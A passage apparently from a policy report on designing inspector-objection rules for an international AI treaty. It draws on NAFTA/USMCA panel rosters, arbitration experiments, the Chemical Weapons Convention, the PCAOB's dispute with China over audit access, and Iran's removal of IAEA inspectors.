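The North American trade agreements set a fixed limit on peremptory objections. Chapter 19 of NAFTA set up panels to review duties that one country had imposed on another's goods because they were subsidised or sold unfairly cheaply. Its text, published by the International Trade Administration (2023), an American government agency, called for a roster of at least 75 people, with each country choosing at least 25. The two governments in a dispute each appointed two panellists, normally from the roster, and then had to agree on a fifth. Each could reject up to four of the other's candidates without giving a reason. They did so simultaneously and in confidence, so neither could wait to see whom the other had rejected. The USMCA has the same limit, roster size and procedure, according to the text published by Global Affairs Canada,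 the Canadian foreign ministry. The three governments planned to review the USMCA in 2026 and could revise it or phase it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026).

The limit works together with a deadline. If a government rejects a candidate and the appointing side hasn't chosen another within 45 days of the request for a panel, the place is filled on the 46th day by lot from that side's names on the roster. Four objections leave at least 21 of the side's 25 candidates available, so a government can't use them to keep the place empty. The Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* explains that under Chapter 20, where there was usually no roster to draw from, a government could block a panel by rejecting every candidate.

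An AI treaty could borrow the small limit, long list and automatic replacement, but it should not be assumed that four is the right limit. Trade panellists need only "general familiarity with international trade law" and a majority must be lawyers, so most of the remaining 21 candidates could presumably do the job about as well as the four a government rejects. In the inspectorate with 12 training-run specialists, four objections would remove a third of the people with that skill. The two governments in a trade dispute also restrain each other because each has the same number of objections to use against the other, and an inspectorate lacks that restraint.

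The 2015 Iran nuclear deal restricted Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Its text appears in *UNSC Res 2231*, the UN Security Council resolution that endorsed it. Paragraph 67.3 of the deal's first annex committed Iran to increase the number of designated IAEA inspectors to between 130 and 150 within nine months of the deal's implementation. Even 130 is more inspectors than the OPCW has for all its member states. The deal shows that a state can agree to accept a specific number of inspectors, but Iran was under heavy sanctions at the time, and a powerful state negotiating an AI treaty might not be under any such pressure.

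The target did not limit Iran's objections, so Iran could reject any number of inspectors and still meet it if the IAEA had enough other candidates. Nor did the paragraph mention skills or experience. A headcount alone would not prevent a removal like Iran's in 2023, which took away experienced inspectors, because a state can reject experts and accept beginners in their place. An AI treaty would need to set a minimum number of inspectors with each skill, and perhaps require that some of them have several years' experience.

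### Objections with and without reasons

Any limit on objections hurts an honest state that has good reasons to reject more people than the limit allows. For example, several candidates might have recently worked for a rival of the company under inspection. If rejecting them used up all the state's objections, it could not reject someone it distrusted but had no evidence against. A treaty can avoid this by giving each state a few peremptory objections, which require no reason, and an unlimited number of objections for cause.

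Objections for cause suit problems that an outsider can check, such as a recent job with a competitor, shares in one, a close relative who works there, or a past leak of confidential information. Peremptory objections, which require no explanation, are for suspicions the state can't prove or doesn't want to explain. For example, a government might have learned from an intercepted message that an inspector works for a foreign intelligence service. Explaining its objection could reveal that it can read the messages, so it could use a peremptory objection instead.

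The grounds for objecting for cause have to be narrow, or states could use them to get around the limit on peremptory objections. A ground such as "risk to confidential information" would cover every good specialist. The treaty could state that expertise in the technology under inspection is never a cause for objection. It would also need to define carefully which past employment disqualifies an inspector. A rule against anyone who has worked for a foreign AI company in the past five years would exclude most qualified people, but a rule limited to direct competitors of the company under inspection would exclude far fewer.

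It also matters who judges cause. If the objecting state does, it has in effect unlimited peremptory objections. The secretariat has the relevant records, but it chose the inspector and may be reluctant to admit a mistake. The governing body is made up of governments, which may vote according to their alliances. NAFTA's Chapter 19 left the decision to the two governments in the dispute, and a panellist accused of breaking the code of conduct was removed only if both agreed. Either government could therefore protect its own appointee by refusing. The USMCA keeps the same rule.

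Chapter 19 also had an independent procedure, but it was available only after a panel had issued its decision. A government could allege that a panellist was guilty of gross misconduct, bias or a serious conflict of interest. It also had to show that this had materially affected the decision and threatened the integrity of the review process. A committee of three current or former judges then heard the case. They came from a list of 15, five named by each country. Each government in the dispute picked one judge, and a draw decided which government picked the third. The committee had to be in place within 15 days of the request, its rules were to provide for a decision within 90 days, and the decision was binding.

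A similar committee could judge objections to AI inspectors before they take part in any inspection. Ninety days would be acceptable for a standing roster, since states object to most names long before an inspection. If every objection for cause suspended an inspector during the review, a state could keep out all 12 specialists for three months by making an allegation against each. But if inspectors could always keep working until the committee decided, an honest state might have to admit someone with a serious conflict of interest. One solution would be to let the state use a peremptory objection to keep the inspector out during the review, and to return that objection if the committee upholds the complaint. A state could then never keep out more people than its limit allows unless the committee had upheld its complaints.

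### Experiments on rejecting arbitrators

There is little evidence on how governments would use a limited number of objections to inspectors, but economists have studied a similar problem in arbitration. When an employer and a union need an arbitrator, an agency often sends them a list of names and lets each side reject some. In *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2014) compared this procedure, called veto-rank, with an alternative of their own.

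Under veto-rank, the list has an odd number of names, n. Each side independently rejects (n − 1)/2 of them (two out of five, for example) and ranks the rest. The arbitrator is the person with the best combined ranking among those neither side rejected. If both sides answer honestly, neither gets an arbitrator from below the middle of its own ranking of all n names, and no other candidate would suit both sides better.

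However, each side may gain by answering dishonestly. Suppose the employer likes Alice best and Bob second, while the union likes Bob best and Alice second. Both rank Carol third and like Dan and Eve least. If both are honest, they reject Dan and Eve, and a lottery decides between Alice and Bob. The employer can do better by rejecting Bob and Eve and relying on the union to reject Dan, which makes Alice the winner. But if the union likewise rejects Alice, they end up with Carol, whom both like less than Alice or Bob. De Clippel and colleagues prove that when people act strategically, no procedure in which both sides choose simultaneously can guarantee both good properties.

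They then tested the procedures on 158 students at New York University, who played 40 rounds in changing pairs. The five options were worth between nothing and one dollar, and their value to each player varied between blocks of rounds. Under veto-rank, only 26% to 50% of choices were truthful, depending on how far the players' interests conflicted. The untruthful players' rejections changed with their opponents' preferences, so they weren't choosing at random. Between 9% and 27% of the outcomes lacked at least one of the two good properties. Practice helped when the players' interests were completely opposed, but did not reduce the bad outcomes in the other three cases.

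Records from New Jersey suggest that employers behave strategically too. In 249 instances from 1985 to 1996, an employer twice faced a choice that included the same two arbitrators, neither of whom had been selected in between. The employer reversed its ranking of the two in about a third of these instances. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because some employers may have changed their minds.

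These results apply only partly to an inspectorate. In arbitration both sides reject names, which tends to remove the candidates either side dislikes most and leave those in the middle. In an inspectorate only the state objects, which pushes the choice in one direction. The state also has no reason to save an objection in the hope that an opponent will reject the same person. A cheating state's simplest strategy is to reject the specialists it fears most.

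A state trying to keep out specialist inspectors might also reject some harmless generalists to make its objections look random. If it has an unlimited right to object, it can do this and still reject every specialist. Under a strict limit, each objection to a generalist leaves one fewer for a specialist.

De Clippel and colleagues proposed an alternative called shortlisting. One side picks (n + 1)/2 of the n names on the list, and the other side chooses the arbitrator from those. With five names, the shortlist has three. In the experiment, shortlisting produced bad outcomes in 3% to 18% of cases, and it did better than veto-rank by a statistically significant margin in three of the four sets of preferences. Arbitration agencies were not using it at the time.

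A treaty secretariat could adapt shortlisting by offering the state three specialists for each specialist post and requiring it to choose one. The state could then avoid any two people it distrusted, but it could not leave the post empty. If five specialists are available and a cheating state wants the least able, the secretariat's best strategy is to offer the three most able, and the state then takes the third best. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse the third-best specialist is than the best. If only three people have a skill, the cheating state would always get the weakest of them.

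### How states and secretariats could get around a limit

A limit that protects specialists as a group may not protect the best of them. Of the 12 specialists in the example, perhaps five have trained large AI models themselves, while the others only took a course on how to recognise training runs. A state with five objections could reject those five. The inspectorate would still have 350 specialist days, but its teams might miss a well-disguised violation. The secretariat could treat the five as a separate skill group with its own limit. If the hardest inspections needed 100 days of their time, the formula would allow the state to reject three. The state could infer from such a group whom the secretariat values most, although it can already learn much of that from the candidates' certificates of qualifications.

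A specialist whom a state has rejected could also advise the inspection team remotely. The team could describe what it had found and ask the specialist what to check next. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors communicate with headquarters throughout their stay, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The convention bars rejected inspectors from taking part in verification activities on the state's territory, but does not mention advice given from elsewhere. A state might argue that such advice counts as taking part, so an AI treaty should explicitly allow it. Remote advice would be a poor substitute for having the specialist on site, because a less expert colleague may not notice what is worth describing.

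Secretariats can misuse the rules too. In arbitration, a side that draws up a shortlist does best by including the candidate it wants along with several whom the other side dislikes even more. Similarly, a secretariat that expects to lose some of its candidates might add people it doesn't need, hoping that the state will use up its objections on them. Someone with links to a hostile intelligence service would work well, because even an honest state would feel bound to object.

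Whether padding works depends on the form of the limit. Padding backfires if the limit is a share of the roster. Adding 40 generalists to the list of 60 would raise a 10% limit from six objections to ten, and the state could use all ten on specialists. Padding also backfires if the state must accept a minimum number of candidates from the roster as a whole, because it could meet the minimum by accepting the generalists. Under a fixed limit for each skill, adding generalists changes nothing unless the state finds them more threatening than the specialists. Unlimited objections for cause further protect an honest state, which could remove a candidate with a provable conflict of interest without using up a peremptory objection.

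Padding the shortlist can also provoke a state into a choice that harms both sides. In one setting that de Clippel and colleagues tested, the student making the shortlist could include a compromise that both players ranked second. Some students instead offered their own favourite with two options that both players disliked. In nearly all the bad outcomes in that setting, the other student had responded by choosing one of the disliked options, even though it cost them money. A government that suspected the secretariat of offering it one expert and two useless candidates might similarly accept a useless one out of resentment.

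A limit based on the total workload gives good protection against allied states coordinating their objections. Suppose that two allies together account for all 350 specialist days. With no limit, both could reject the same eight specialists, and the remaining four would have only 200 days between them, too few for all the inspections. If each state may reject at most five, the worst they can do is reject the same five, which leaves seven specialists and exactly 350 days. Rejecting different people would do less harm, because the specialists one ally rejected could still inspect the other.

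The exception is a site that needs the approval of two states, such as a data centre that one state owns on the other's territory. Objections do the most damage there when the two states reject different people. If each state rejects five of the 12 specialists and their choices don't overlap, only two specialists can inspect the site. Neither ally needs to use an objection on someone the other has already rejected, just as a side in an arbitration need not reject a name it expects its opponent to reject. The treaty should therefore give the two states one shared limit for that site.

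A state may also want to exclude a whole nationality. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Iran's visa restrictions before the 2015 deal effectively disqualified experts from some, mostly Western, countries, which supplied the largest share of the IAEA's inspectors. Under the deal, Iran would "generally allow" inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, consistent with its own laws. This was a real concession, but it was loosely worded and did not cover Americans, because the United States and Iran have had no diplomatic relations since 1980.

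In an AI inspectorate, excluding one nationality could remove much of the available expertise. Suppose six of the 12 specialists are American. If a treaty counted an objection to all Americans as a single objection, that objection would leave the inspectorate with only 300 of the 350 specialist days it needs. If the treaty counted each person separately, a state with a limit of five could not exclude them all. China might refuse to join a treaty that obliged it to admit American inspectors, and the United States might refuse to join one that obliged it to admit Chinese inspectors. The treaty could then openly bar each country's nationals from inspecting the other, but it should not count them when calculating the limit on objections. In this example, six specialists would be left to inspect China, with work for seven. The secretariat would have to recruit at least one more from another country,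 and China would have no peremptory objections in that skill until the secretariat had recruited two.

States can also exclude a group without mentioning nationality. An objection to everyone who trained at certain universities or worked at certain companies might remove nearly the same people as an objection to a nationality. Parties to arbitration already seem to judge arbitrators by professional background. A 1986 study by Bloom and Cavanagh, which de Clippel and colleagues discuss, found that employers ranked economists more highly as arbitrators than unions did. However a state describes the group, the treaty should deduct one of the state's peremptory objections for each member on the roster, and another for each member the secretariat adds later.

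## Making each objection costly

A treaty could attach a consequence to each objection that the state would rather avoid, such as a fee or an extra inspection. Unlike a limit, which stops a state from objecting once it has used up its allowance, this would let an honest state with many good reasons to object act on all of them. A state that wanted to remove every specialist would have to accept a large number of fees or extra inspections.

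### When a state decides to pay

A state objects to an inspector when v, the value to it of removing that person, is greater than p, the penalty for objecting. The penalty can be the same every time, or it can rise with the number of people the state is already keeping out.

Suppose a state's first objection costs one unit, its second costs two, and so on. One state suspects two inspectors of passing information to a foreign government, and values removing each of them at 5 units. It objects to both and pays 1 + 2 = 3 units. No one else on the list worries it, so it stops there. Another state is hiding a training run, and values removing each of the 12 specialists who might recognise it at 6.5 units. Its seventh objection would cost 7 units, so it stops at six, pays 21 units and still removes half of the specialists.

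Other prices would produce different results for the same two states:

| Price of each objection | State that fears two people | State that fears 12 specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | Removes 2, pays 8 | Removes 12, pays 48 |
| Always 6 | Removes none | Removes 12, pays 72 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on | Removes 2, pays 3 | Removes 6, pays 21 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on | Removes 2, pays 3 | Removes 3, pays 7 |

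A flat price of 6 deters the state with two honest suspicions but lets the cheating state remove every inspector. A flat price above 6.5 would deter both states. A price that rises with each objection works better because it keeps the price of the first few low.

Even a rising price can't be used to tell why a state objects, because it separates states only by how many inspectors they want to remove. A cheating state that feared only two specialists would pay 3 units, the same as the honest state, and an honest state that distrusted 12 inspectors would look like a cheating one.

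A price also fails when the state has enough at stake. The inspectorate in this example can lose five of its 12 specialists and still do all its work, so six objections are too many. Doubling the price each time would solve that problem, but only if the drafters had guessed correctly that the state valued each removal at about 6.5. A government hiding a decisive military project might value each removal at 100. It would then remove all 12 specialists for 78 units if the price rose by one each time, or seven of them for 127 units if the price doubled. A limit of five objections would leave the inspectorate enough specialists in both cases, so a treaty needs a limit as well as a price.

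The limit also helps when a state would gain little unless it removed all 12 specialists, since one who remains may be enough to recognise a disguised training run. If the treaty only put a price on objections, the state would compare the gain from removing all 12 with the total price of 78, and object to everybody or to nobody. If the treaty also limited it to five objections, they would gain it little, and it might not make them.

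The price, like a limit, should depend on how many people a state is currently keeping out, and the state should pay again every year it keeps them out. If the count reset every January, the cheating state could remove two specialists a year for three years and pay 9 units instead of 21.

### What a state could pay with

Measuring the consequences of an objection in common units is a simplification, because the same consequence can hurt one state much more than another. The best consequences do little harm to an honest state but a lot to a cheating one.

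Requiring written reasons for each objection is probably the mildest deterrent. A cheating state can always write that an inspector threatens its secrets, but the secretariat can compare that reason with the state's other decisions. If the state rejects one engineer for having worked at a rival company and accepts a less able one from the same company, the secretariat can point out the inconsistency. Invented reasons become harder to keep consistent over several years, though a government with good lawyers could still manage it without much difficulty.

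The secretariat could also make objections hurt a state's reputation by telling all member states, or the public, how many specialists each government is keeping out and in which skills. This would matter most to a government that wants others to believe it is complying, and less to one already under open suspicion. A government might even gain support at home by rejecting an expert from a hostile country.

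Requiring a state that rejects an inspector to accept an equally skilled replacement comes closest to the ideal. The state can still keep out a person it distrusts, but it gains nothing by objecting in order to avoid that person's skill. The original inspector should stay designated until the replacement is in place, or the state could delay by arguing about who is equally skilled. The rule works only if an equally skilled replacement exists, and there may not be one for the scarcest AI skills.

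A state could also pay for the delay it causes, at a daily rate that covers the waiting team and the rearranged schedule. That would protect the inspectorate's budget, but it wouldn't make up for what inspectors missed in the meantime. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets no charge for a state that objects to inspectors. It does, however, require the governing body to examine whether a state that abuses its right to request a challenge inspection should bear some of the expense.

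A treaty could require a state that rejects an expert inspector to admit a less specialised team for longer, or to accept additional sensors. If the expert could check a site in ten days and the team would need 30, the state would have to admit the team for 30 days or accept the sensors. A cheating state would then face more chances of discovery, but only if the substitutes could recognise the violation given enough time. An honest state with valuable secrets would suffer too, because more people would spend longer near them. It might prefer sensors that measure only power use or network traffic.

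The heaviest penalty for objecting is losing a benefit of the treaty, such as the right to import AI chips. Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the conference of member states restrict or suspend a state's rights under the treaty, but only after the state has failed to correct a compliance problem within a set time. The Convention gives states the right to reject inspectors, so a state that does so could argue that it has no compliance problem to correct. An AI treaty would avoid that argument by stating which benefit a state loses and after how many objections.

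### Treaties that discourage refusal

Article IX of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* gives states a small reason not to refuse an observer. A state that requests a challenge inspection of another may ask to send a representative to watch. The inspected state "shall, as a rule, accept" the observer. It may refuse, but the final report must then record the refusal. The Director-General sends that report to every member state, with the inspectors' assessment of how much access and cooperation they received.

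This consequence requires no vote and no judgement about motives. The state doesn't have to explain itself, and other governments can draw their own conclusions. An AI treaty could apply the same rule to specialists by having each inspection report list the skills the team lacked because of the state's objections. A finding of "no violation" would then carry less weight if nobody on the team could recognise a violation. The Convention applies this rule to observers but not to inspectors, perhaps because a state can do less damage by excluding an observer than by excluding an inspector.

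The European Convention for the Prevention of Torture set up a committee that visits prisons and other places of detention and may bring experts to assist it. Under Article 14, a state may refuse an expert only "exceptionally". A government could easily call a refusal exceptional if it had rejected one expert in ten years, but not if it had rejected six out of 12. Repeated refusals therefore weaken a state's legal position, even though the article sets no limit on their number. The word is still weak protection on its own, because Article 14 attaches no penalty to a refusal that isn't exceptional.

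Both rules are better evidence of what states will sign than of what changes their behaviour. A state with a serious violation to hide would readily accept a critical sentence in a report. The United States set a much heavier penalty in 2020, which provides better evidence of how a government responds.

### How the United States gained access to Chinese auditors

Companies that sell shares to the American public must publish audited accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress created, inspects the firms that audit them. It works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for years it could not fully inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. China refused access on grounds of national security, according to the trade publication CFO.

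The U.S. *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* (2020) attached a penalty to that refusal. Every year, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, must identify companies whose auditors the PCAOB can't inspect completely because of a foreign government's position. After three such years in a row, the SEC "shall prohibit" trading in the company's shares on American exchanges and in over-the-counter markets. The company can end the ban by hiring an auditor that the PCAOB has inspected. After that, one more year of incomplete inspection brings a new ban of at least five years.

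Companies on the list must also file evidence that the foreign government doesn't own or control them. Foreign companies on the list must disclose how much of their stock the government holds and name any Chinese Communist Party officials on their boards. The Act therefore combines publicity with a trading ban, and a second ban is harsher than the first.

The PCAOB formally found in December 2021 that Chinese authorities were obstructing it, which started the three-year count. By April 2022 China's securities regulator was helping the PCAOB obtain documents for investigations. On 26 August 2022 the two sides signed an agreement made up of a general statement and separate protocols on inspections and investigations, as the SEC's *Statement of Protocol* explains. China had given way in the second year, before any company could face a ban.

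The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) sets out three conditions the agreement had to meet. The PCAOB alone would choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine. Its staff would see complete audit papers and could keep the information they needed. They could also interview and take testimony from anyone involved in the audits. To test whether the signed agreement would be kept, the PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks from September to November.

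They inspected KPMG Huazhen, a firm in mainland China, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. They deliberately chose the kinds of audits that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. They began with five audits and later added three more, one of them after a firm disclosed new information on the first day. They read thousands of unredacted pages. They also tested the authorities by setting two deadlines for transferring documents, and the authorities met both.

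On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its finding of obstruction. Its chair, Erica Williams, said that access was possible only because of the leverage the Act had created (PCAOB 2022). She had an interest in praising Congress, which oversees her field, but the timing supports her. Obstruction had lasted for as long as the PCAOB had sought access, and it ended less than two years after Congress set a deadline. Chinese companies' need for foreign capital may also have contributed, although the threat also depended on that need.

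Williams warned that access did not mean the Chinese firms were free of problems. The inspectors had found numerous potential deficiencies, similar in type and number to those in other first inspections around the world. The PCAOB later fined China-based affiliates of PwC $7 million, according to Compliance Week's *All Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act articles*. It also revoked the registration of a small Hong Kong firm over audits of the coffee chain Luckin and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US audit board chair presses China inspection access on last day*. These cases suggest that the access China granted was more than a formality.

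Two weeks after the PCAOB's finding, Congress shortened the deadline from three years to two, according to the SEC's *Trading Prohibitions on Foreign Companies Under the HFCAA*. The PCAOB can reconsider at any time if China obstructs it again, so the threat remained after China complied.

American officials were less confident by 2026. In February the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told a Senate committee that new PCAOB members would examine whether access was really robust. *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) described suspicions that China might be gaming the agreement. In October the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, became the first head of the organisation to visit China, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). He spent four days there, watched inspections in Shanghai and met Chinese regulators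 in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that the American side insisted it did not lower its standards for inspections in China.

The inspections in Shanghai were an improvement on 2022, when the fieldwork took place in Hong Kong. But China has since introduced rules against cooperating with foreign laws it considers improper, according to The Standard's *US warns recent Beijing rules make China 'riskier' for firms* (2026). If China applied these rules to audit firms, it could block inspections again, and the American deadline would start running again.

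### What an AI treaty could copy

The most useful feature for an AI treaty is the automatic trigger. Once the PCAOB has made its findings and the deadline has passed, the SEC must impose the ban, even if the government would rather use it as a bargaining chip. Without such a rule, a government can delay penalties. Mondaq's *Trump’s China Visit Will Likely Extend Trade Truce* cites a June 2026 Reuters report that the US Department of Commerce had delayed adding more than 100 Chinese companies to its export blacklist. A state that expects such delays has less reason to fear a penalty.

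The trigger requires judgement, because the PCAOB has to decide whether it can inspect "completely". The breadth of that test is an advantage, because it covers obstruction that the 2022 agreement didn't address. None of the agreement's three conditions concerned which inspectors the PCAOB could send, but if China admitted junior staff and refused visas to the most experienced, the PCAOB could still find that it was unable to inspect completely. An AI treaty could similarly base its penalty on whether the secretariat had been able to use the skills an inspection required. A finding that it had not would start the penalty, and a state that disagreed could take the dispute to the governing body while the penalty ran.

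The Act's timetable would be far too slow for an AI treaty, which would need deadlines of days or weeks. Audit papers still exist a year later, so a delayed inspection can find much the same evidence as a prompt one. A training run may finish within months, and its traces are easier to remove. With a two-year deadline, a state could refuse specialists, complete a banned project and readmit them before the penalty took effect.

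The strong market behind the ban would be much harder to copy. The United States controlled access to its own exchanges and could impose the ban without any other country's consent. A treaty organisation has no market of its own, so it would have to rely on member states to impose the penalty together, and each would have a reason to leave the burden to the others. Even the American ban would have hurt some Americans, because investors holding the shares would have had few ways to sell them.

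Advanced AI chips are the nearest equivalent to the American stock market, since a few countries supply most of them. But a ban on imports works only against a state that needs them, so it would not deter the United States, whose companies design many of the best chips. Nor would it immediately stop a state that already had enough chips for its secret project, and over time it would encourage that state to build its own supply. Trivium China's *Turmoil at the Top* reported that President Trump has used this argument in favour of selling chips to China, saying that otherwise "they're going to make them themselves".

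Delaying a state's own projects would hurt chip producers too. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the largest training runs can't begin until American and Chinese inspectors have approved them. A treaty could extend this rule so that if a state rejected a specialist, no new run of that size could start there until an equally skilled replacement was in place. The rule would not directly stop a secret run, but it would delay the lawful projects of the state's leading companies, giving them a reason to press their government to accept the specialist. The American law put similar pressure on China through companies that wanted to keep their American listings.

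### Rich states and secret reasons

A rich state might treat any fee as a minor expense. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, 100,000 chips would cost about $3 billion. A $1 million fee per objection would be about a three-thousandth of that, while a small country with one modest data centre might struggle to pay it. Scaling the fee to national income or to the number of chips a state owns would be fairer, but governments can afford very large sums for projects they consider vital to their security. A fee might also make objections look more respectable, because a state that had paid could say it had met its obligations.

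Payments are therefore best used only to cover the inspectorate's expenses. Equal replacements, extra inspections and delayed training runs would do more to deter a rich state, because it can't avoid them by spending more. A state might still accept any of these consequences to protect a valuable enough secret, and then only the limit on objections would stop it from rejecting the remaining specialists.

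Requiring written reasons could expose the intelligence sources that peremptory objections are meant to protect. Publishing those reasons could also ruin an innocent inspector. The treaty could instead let the state choose between proving its reasons and paying. An objection for cause would cost nothing if the state proved its case, and the proof could stay confidential. A peremptory objection would carry the rising price. The state with two suspects in the earlier example could then remove both for 3 units without saying anything about its source.

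Silence wouldn't protect the source completely. A foreign intelligence service that recruits an inspector, and sees a state reject that person a week later, may conclude that someone revealed the recruitment. The state could hide its knowledge by also rejecting two innocent inspectors, but four objections would cost 10 units, the full value of removing the two suspects. If the inspector isn't due to visit soon, the state might do better to wait. The secretariat could help by publishing only yearly totals of objections for each skill. Those totals might still reveal who was rejected in a group of three specialists, so the secretariat would have to combine the smallest groups before publishing.

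## Sending repeated objections to a governing body

Limits and costs can take effect automatically, but they will not settle every dispute. A state may exceed its limit and claim an exception, or several permitted objections may together remove a skill that the inspectorate needs. Somebody then has to decide whether the rejected inspector may work. Existing treaties leave this decision to the governing body, which hears the case after the secretariat refers it. Referral does not help the inspectorate if the case never reaches the governing body or if the members leave it undecided.

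### What the older clauses require

Under the IAEA annex of 1961, the Director General "may refer" a state's repeated refusals to the Board "if, in his opinion" they would impede inspections. He therefore decides whether the refusals would impede inspections and, if he thinks they would, whether to refer them.

INFCIRC/153, a later IAEA text, dropped both phrases. It says that repeated refusal that would impede inspections "would be considered by the Board upon referral by the Director General". The Director General keeps his discretion under this wording, although it looks stricter because it seems to treat the harm as a matter of fact rather than his opinion. The Board considers only what he refers to it, and nothing in the clause obliges him to refer anything.

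Only the Chemical Weapons Convention uses "shall refer". Paragraph 7 of its inspection rules, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, also covers more cases. The refusals need not be repeated or leave the organisation short of inspectors. It is enough if they hamper the secretariat's work in some other way. A state that refused only the few inspectors who understood one class of chemical could therefore face referral. But the duty to refer depends on "the opinion of the Director-General". A Director-General who wants to avoid a quarrel with a powerful member can decline to refer the case without breaking the rule, by concluding that his inspectors can manage.

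| Clause | Refusals covered | Who judges the harm | Must the Director-General refer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA annex, 1961 | Repeated refusals that would impede inspections | The Director General | No |
| INFCIRC/153, 1972 | Repeated refusals that would impede inspections | Not stated | Not stated, but the Board acts only after he does |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, paragraph 7 | Any refusals that leave too few inspectors or hamper the work | The Director-General | Yes, once he judges that they do harm |

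None of these clauses sets a deadline for the case to reach the governing body or for the members to decide it. The IAEA texts leave the Board to take "appropriate action", which could include doing nothing.

All three also concern a state's refusal to accept an inspector. A government that withdraws the designation of someone it accepted years ago could argue that it has refused nobody. Under the IAEA texts, it could add that one letter removing ten people is a single act, not a repeated refusal. These arguments aren't strong, since the same texts treat objections before and after designation alike, but answering the arguments takes time. An AI treaty should count everyone the state is keeping out.

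A Director-General has reason to hesitate before referring a case, because his inspectors need the state's regular cooperation and he may need its vote for reappointment. In the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, the Executive Council appoints the Director-General by a two-thirds majority for a four-year term, renewable once. If that means ten of the council's 15 members, six governments could deny him a second term.

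### Iran's use of the right to object

Iran has objected to inspectors more persistently than the drafters of these clauses probably expected. The Associated Press (2010) reported that Iran barred 38 inspectors in 2007, apparently in retaliation for United Nations sanctions over its refusal to stop enriching uranium. Iran then refused anyone from Germany or the five permanent members of the Security Council. Those five countries have nuclear weapons, and IAEA officials said their experts knew things about weapons research that the agency could not teach.

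By September 2010 Iran had barred more than 40 inspectors. The latest two had reported what they called undeclared nuclear experiments, and Iran removed them, saying they had misreported what they saw. The Director General, Yukiya Amano, told the Board that he had full confidence in both. He said Iran's repeated objections to experienced inspectors hampered the inspection process, and he urged Iran to lift the 2007 ban as well.

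Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an OPCW Director-General who shared Amano's opinion would have had to refer the case, because paragraph 7 applies when rejecting inspectors "hampers" the inspectorate's work. But Amano also assured reporters that safeguards remained effective, and said that the problem was "not the number of inspectors, but the quality and experience". The head of an inspectorate has to persuade governments that its inspections still work, and using a referral clause means conceding that they may not. Some Western governments on the Board thought there was a case that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement. But the agreement sets no number at which objections become a violation, so Iran could answer that it was exercising a right.

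On 16 September 2023 Iran withdrew the designations of several inspectors, shortly after removing another. Rafael Grossi, who had succeeded Amano, said in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (Grossi, 2023) that the agency had lost about a third of the core group of its most experienced inspectors for Iran. He said they had unique knowledge of enrichment technology and had done essential work at Iran's enrichment plants. He condemned the withdrawals as "disproportionate and unprecedented" but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted them.

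Iran's foreign ministry defended the decision by citing Article 9 of the agreement, which corresponds to paragraph 9 of INFCIRC/153. The Iranian news agency Tasnim reported in *IAEA Inspectors Whose Designation Was Withdrawn by Iran Are French, German* that the inspectors were French and German. It linked their removal to a statement three days earlier in which 62 countries had criticised Iran. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation later accused the inspectors of having "politically oriented agendas".

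The Board discussed the removals at its quarterly meeting in November. Grossi called them a "very serious blow" at a press conference that day, but the Board took no action against Iran, as Davenport reported in *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* (2023). On 5 June 2024, nearly nine months after the withdrawal, the Board first called on Iran to reverse it, in a resolution that also dealt with unexplained traces of uranium. Iran replied the next day that its position was unchanged and would "remain as it is", according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024).

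Grossi briefly made more progress by negotiating. When he visited Tehran on 14 November 2024, Iran agreed to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors. A week later the Board passed another resolution criticizing Iran. The agency proposed the four inspectors on 12 December, and Iran refused them all within four days because of events around the Board meeting. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2025) describes the exchange.

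Iran had promised only to consider the four inspectors, and more than a year of requests had not restored any of those it removed in 2023, so the Board's pressure probably did not destroy a promising deal. Iran rejected inspectors after sanctions, after a critical statement and after a critical resolution. This timing suggests that it was objecting in protest, for reasons that had little to do with the inspectors themselves. A governing body that answers with another resolution gives such a state another occasion to object. It would do better to stop the excess objections from taking effect, because the state could then no longer bargain with them.

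In August 2025, Iran raised a different kind of objection, to two experienced inspectors who had taken some pages describing the inside of the Fordow enrichment plant back to Vienna after an inspection in May. The agency regretted the oversight and had already returned the pages. It considered the objection "unjustified" because the inspectors had not breached confidentiality, according to the September issue of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Under an AI treaty, this would be an objection for cause, which the committee of judges would decide. The governing body should hear only disputes about how many inspectors, or how much skill, a state may exclude.

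By then Iran had passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, following Israeli and American attacks on its nuclear sites, and the dispute had shifted from which inspectors Iran would accept to whether it would admit any. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. It did so because Iran had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, not because it had rejected inspectors (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). In November 2026 inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). They had been able to visit only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in September (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

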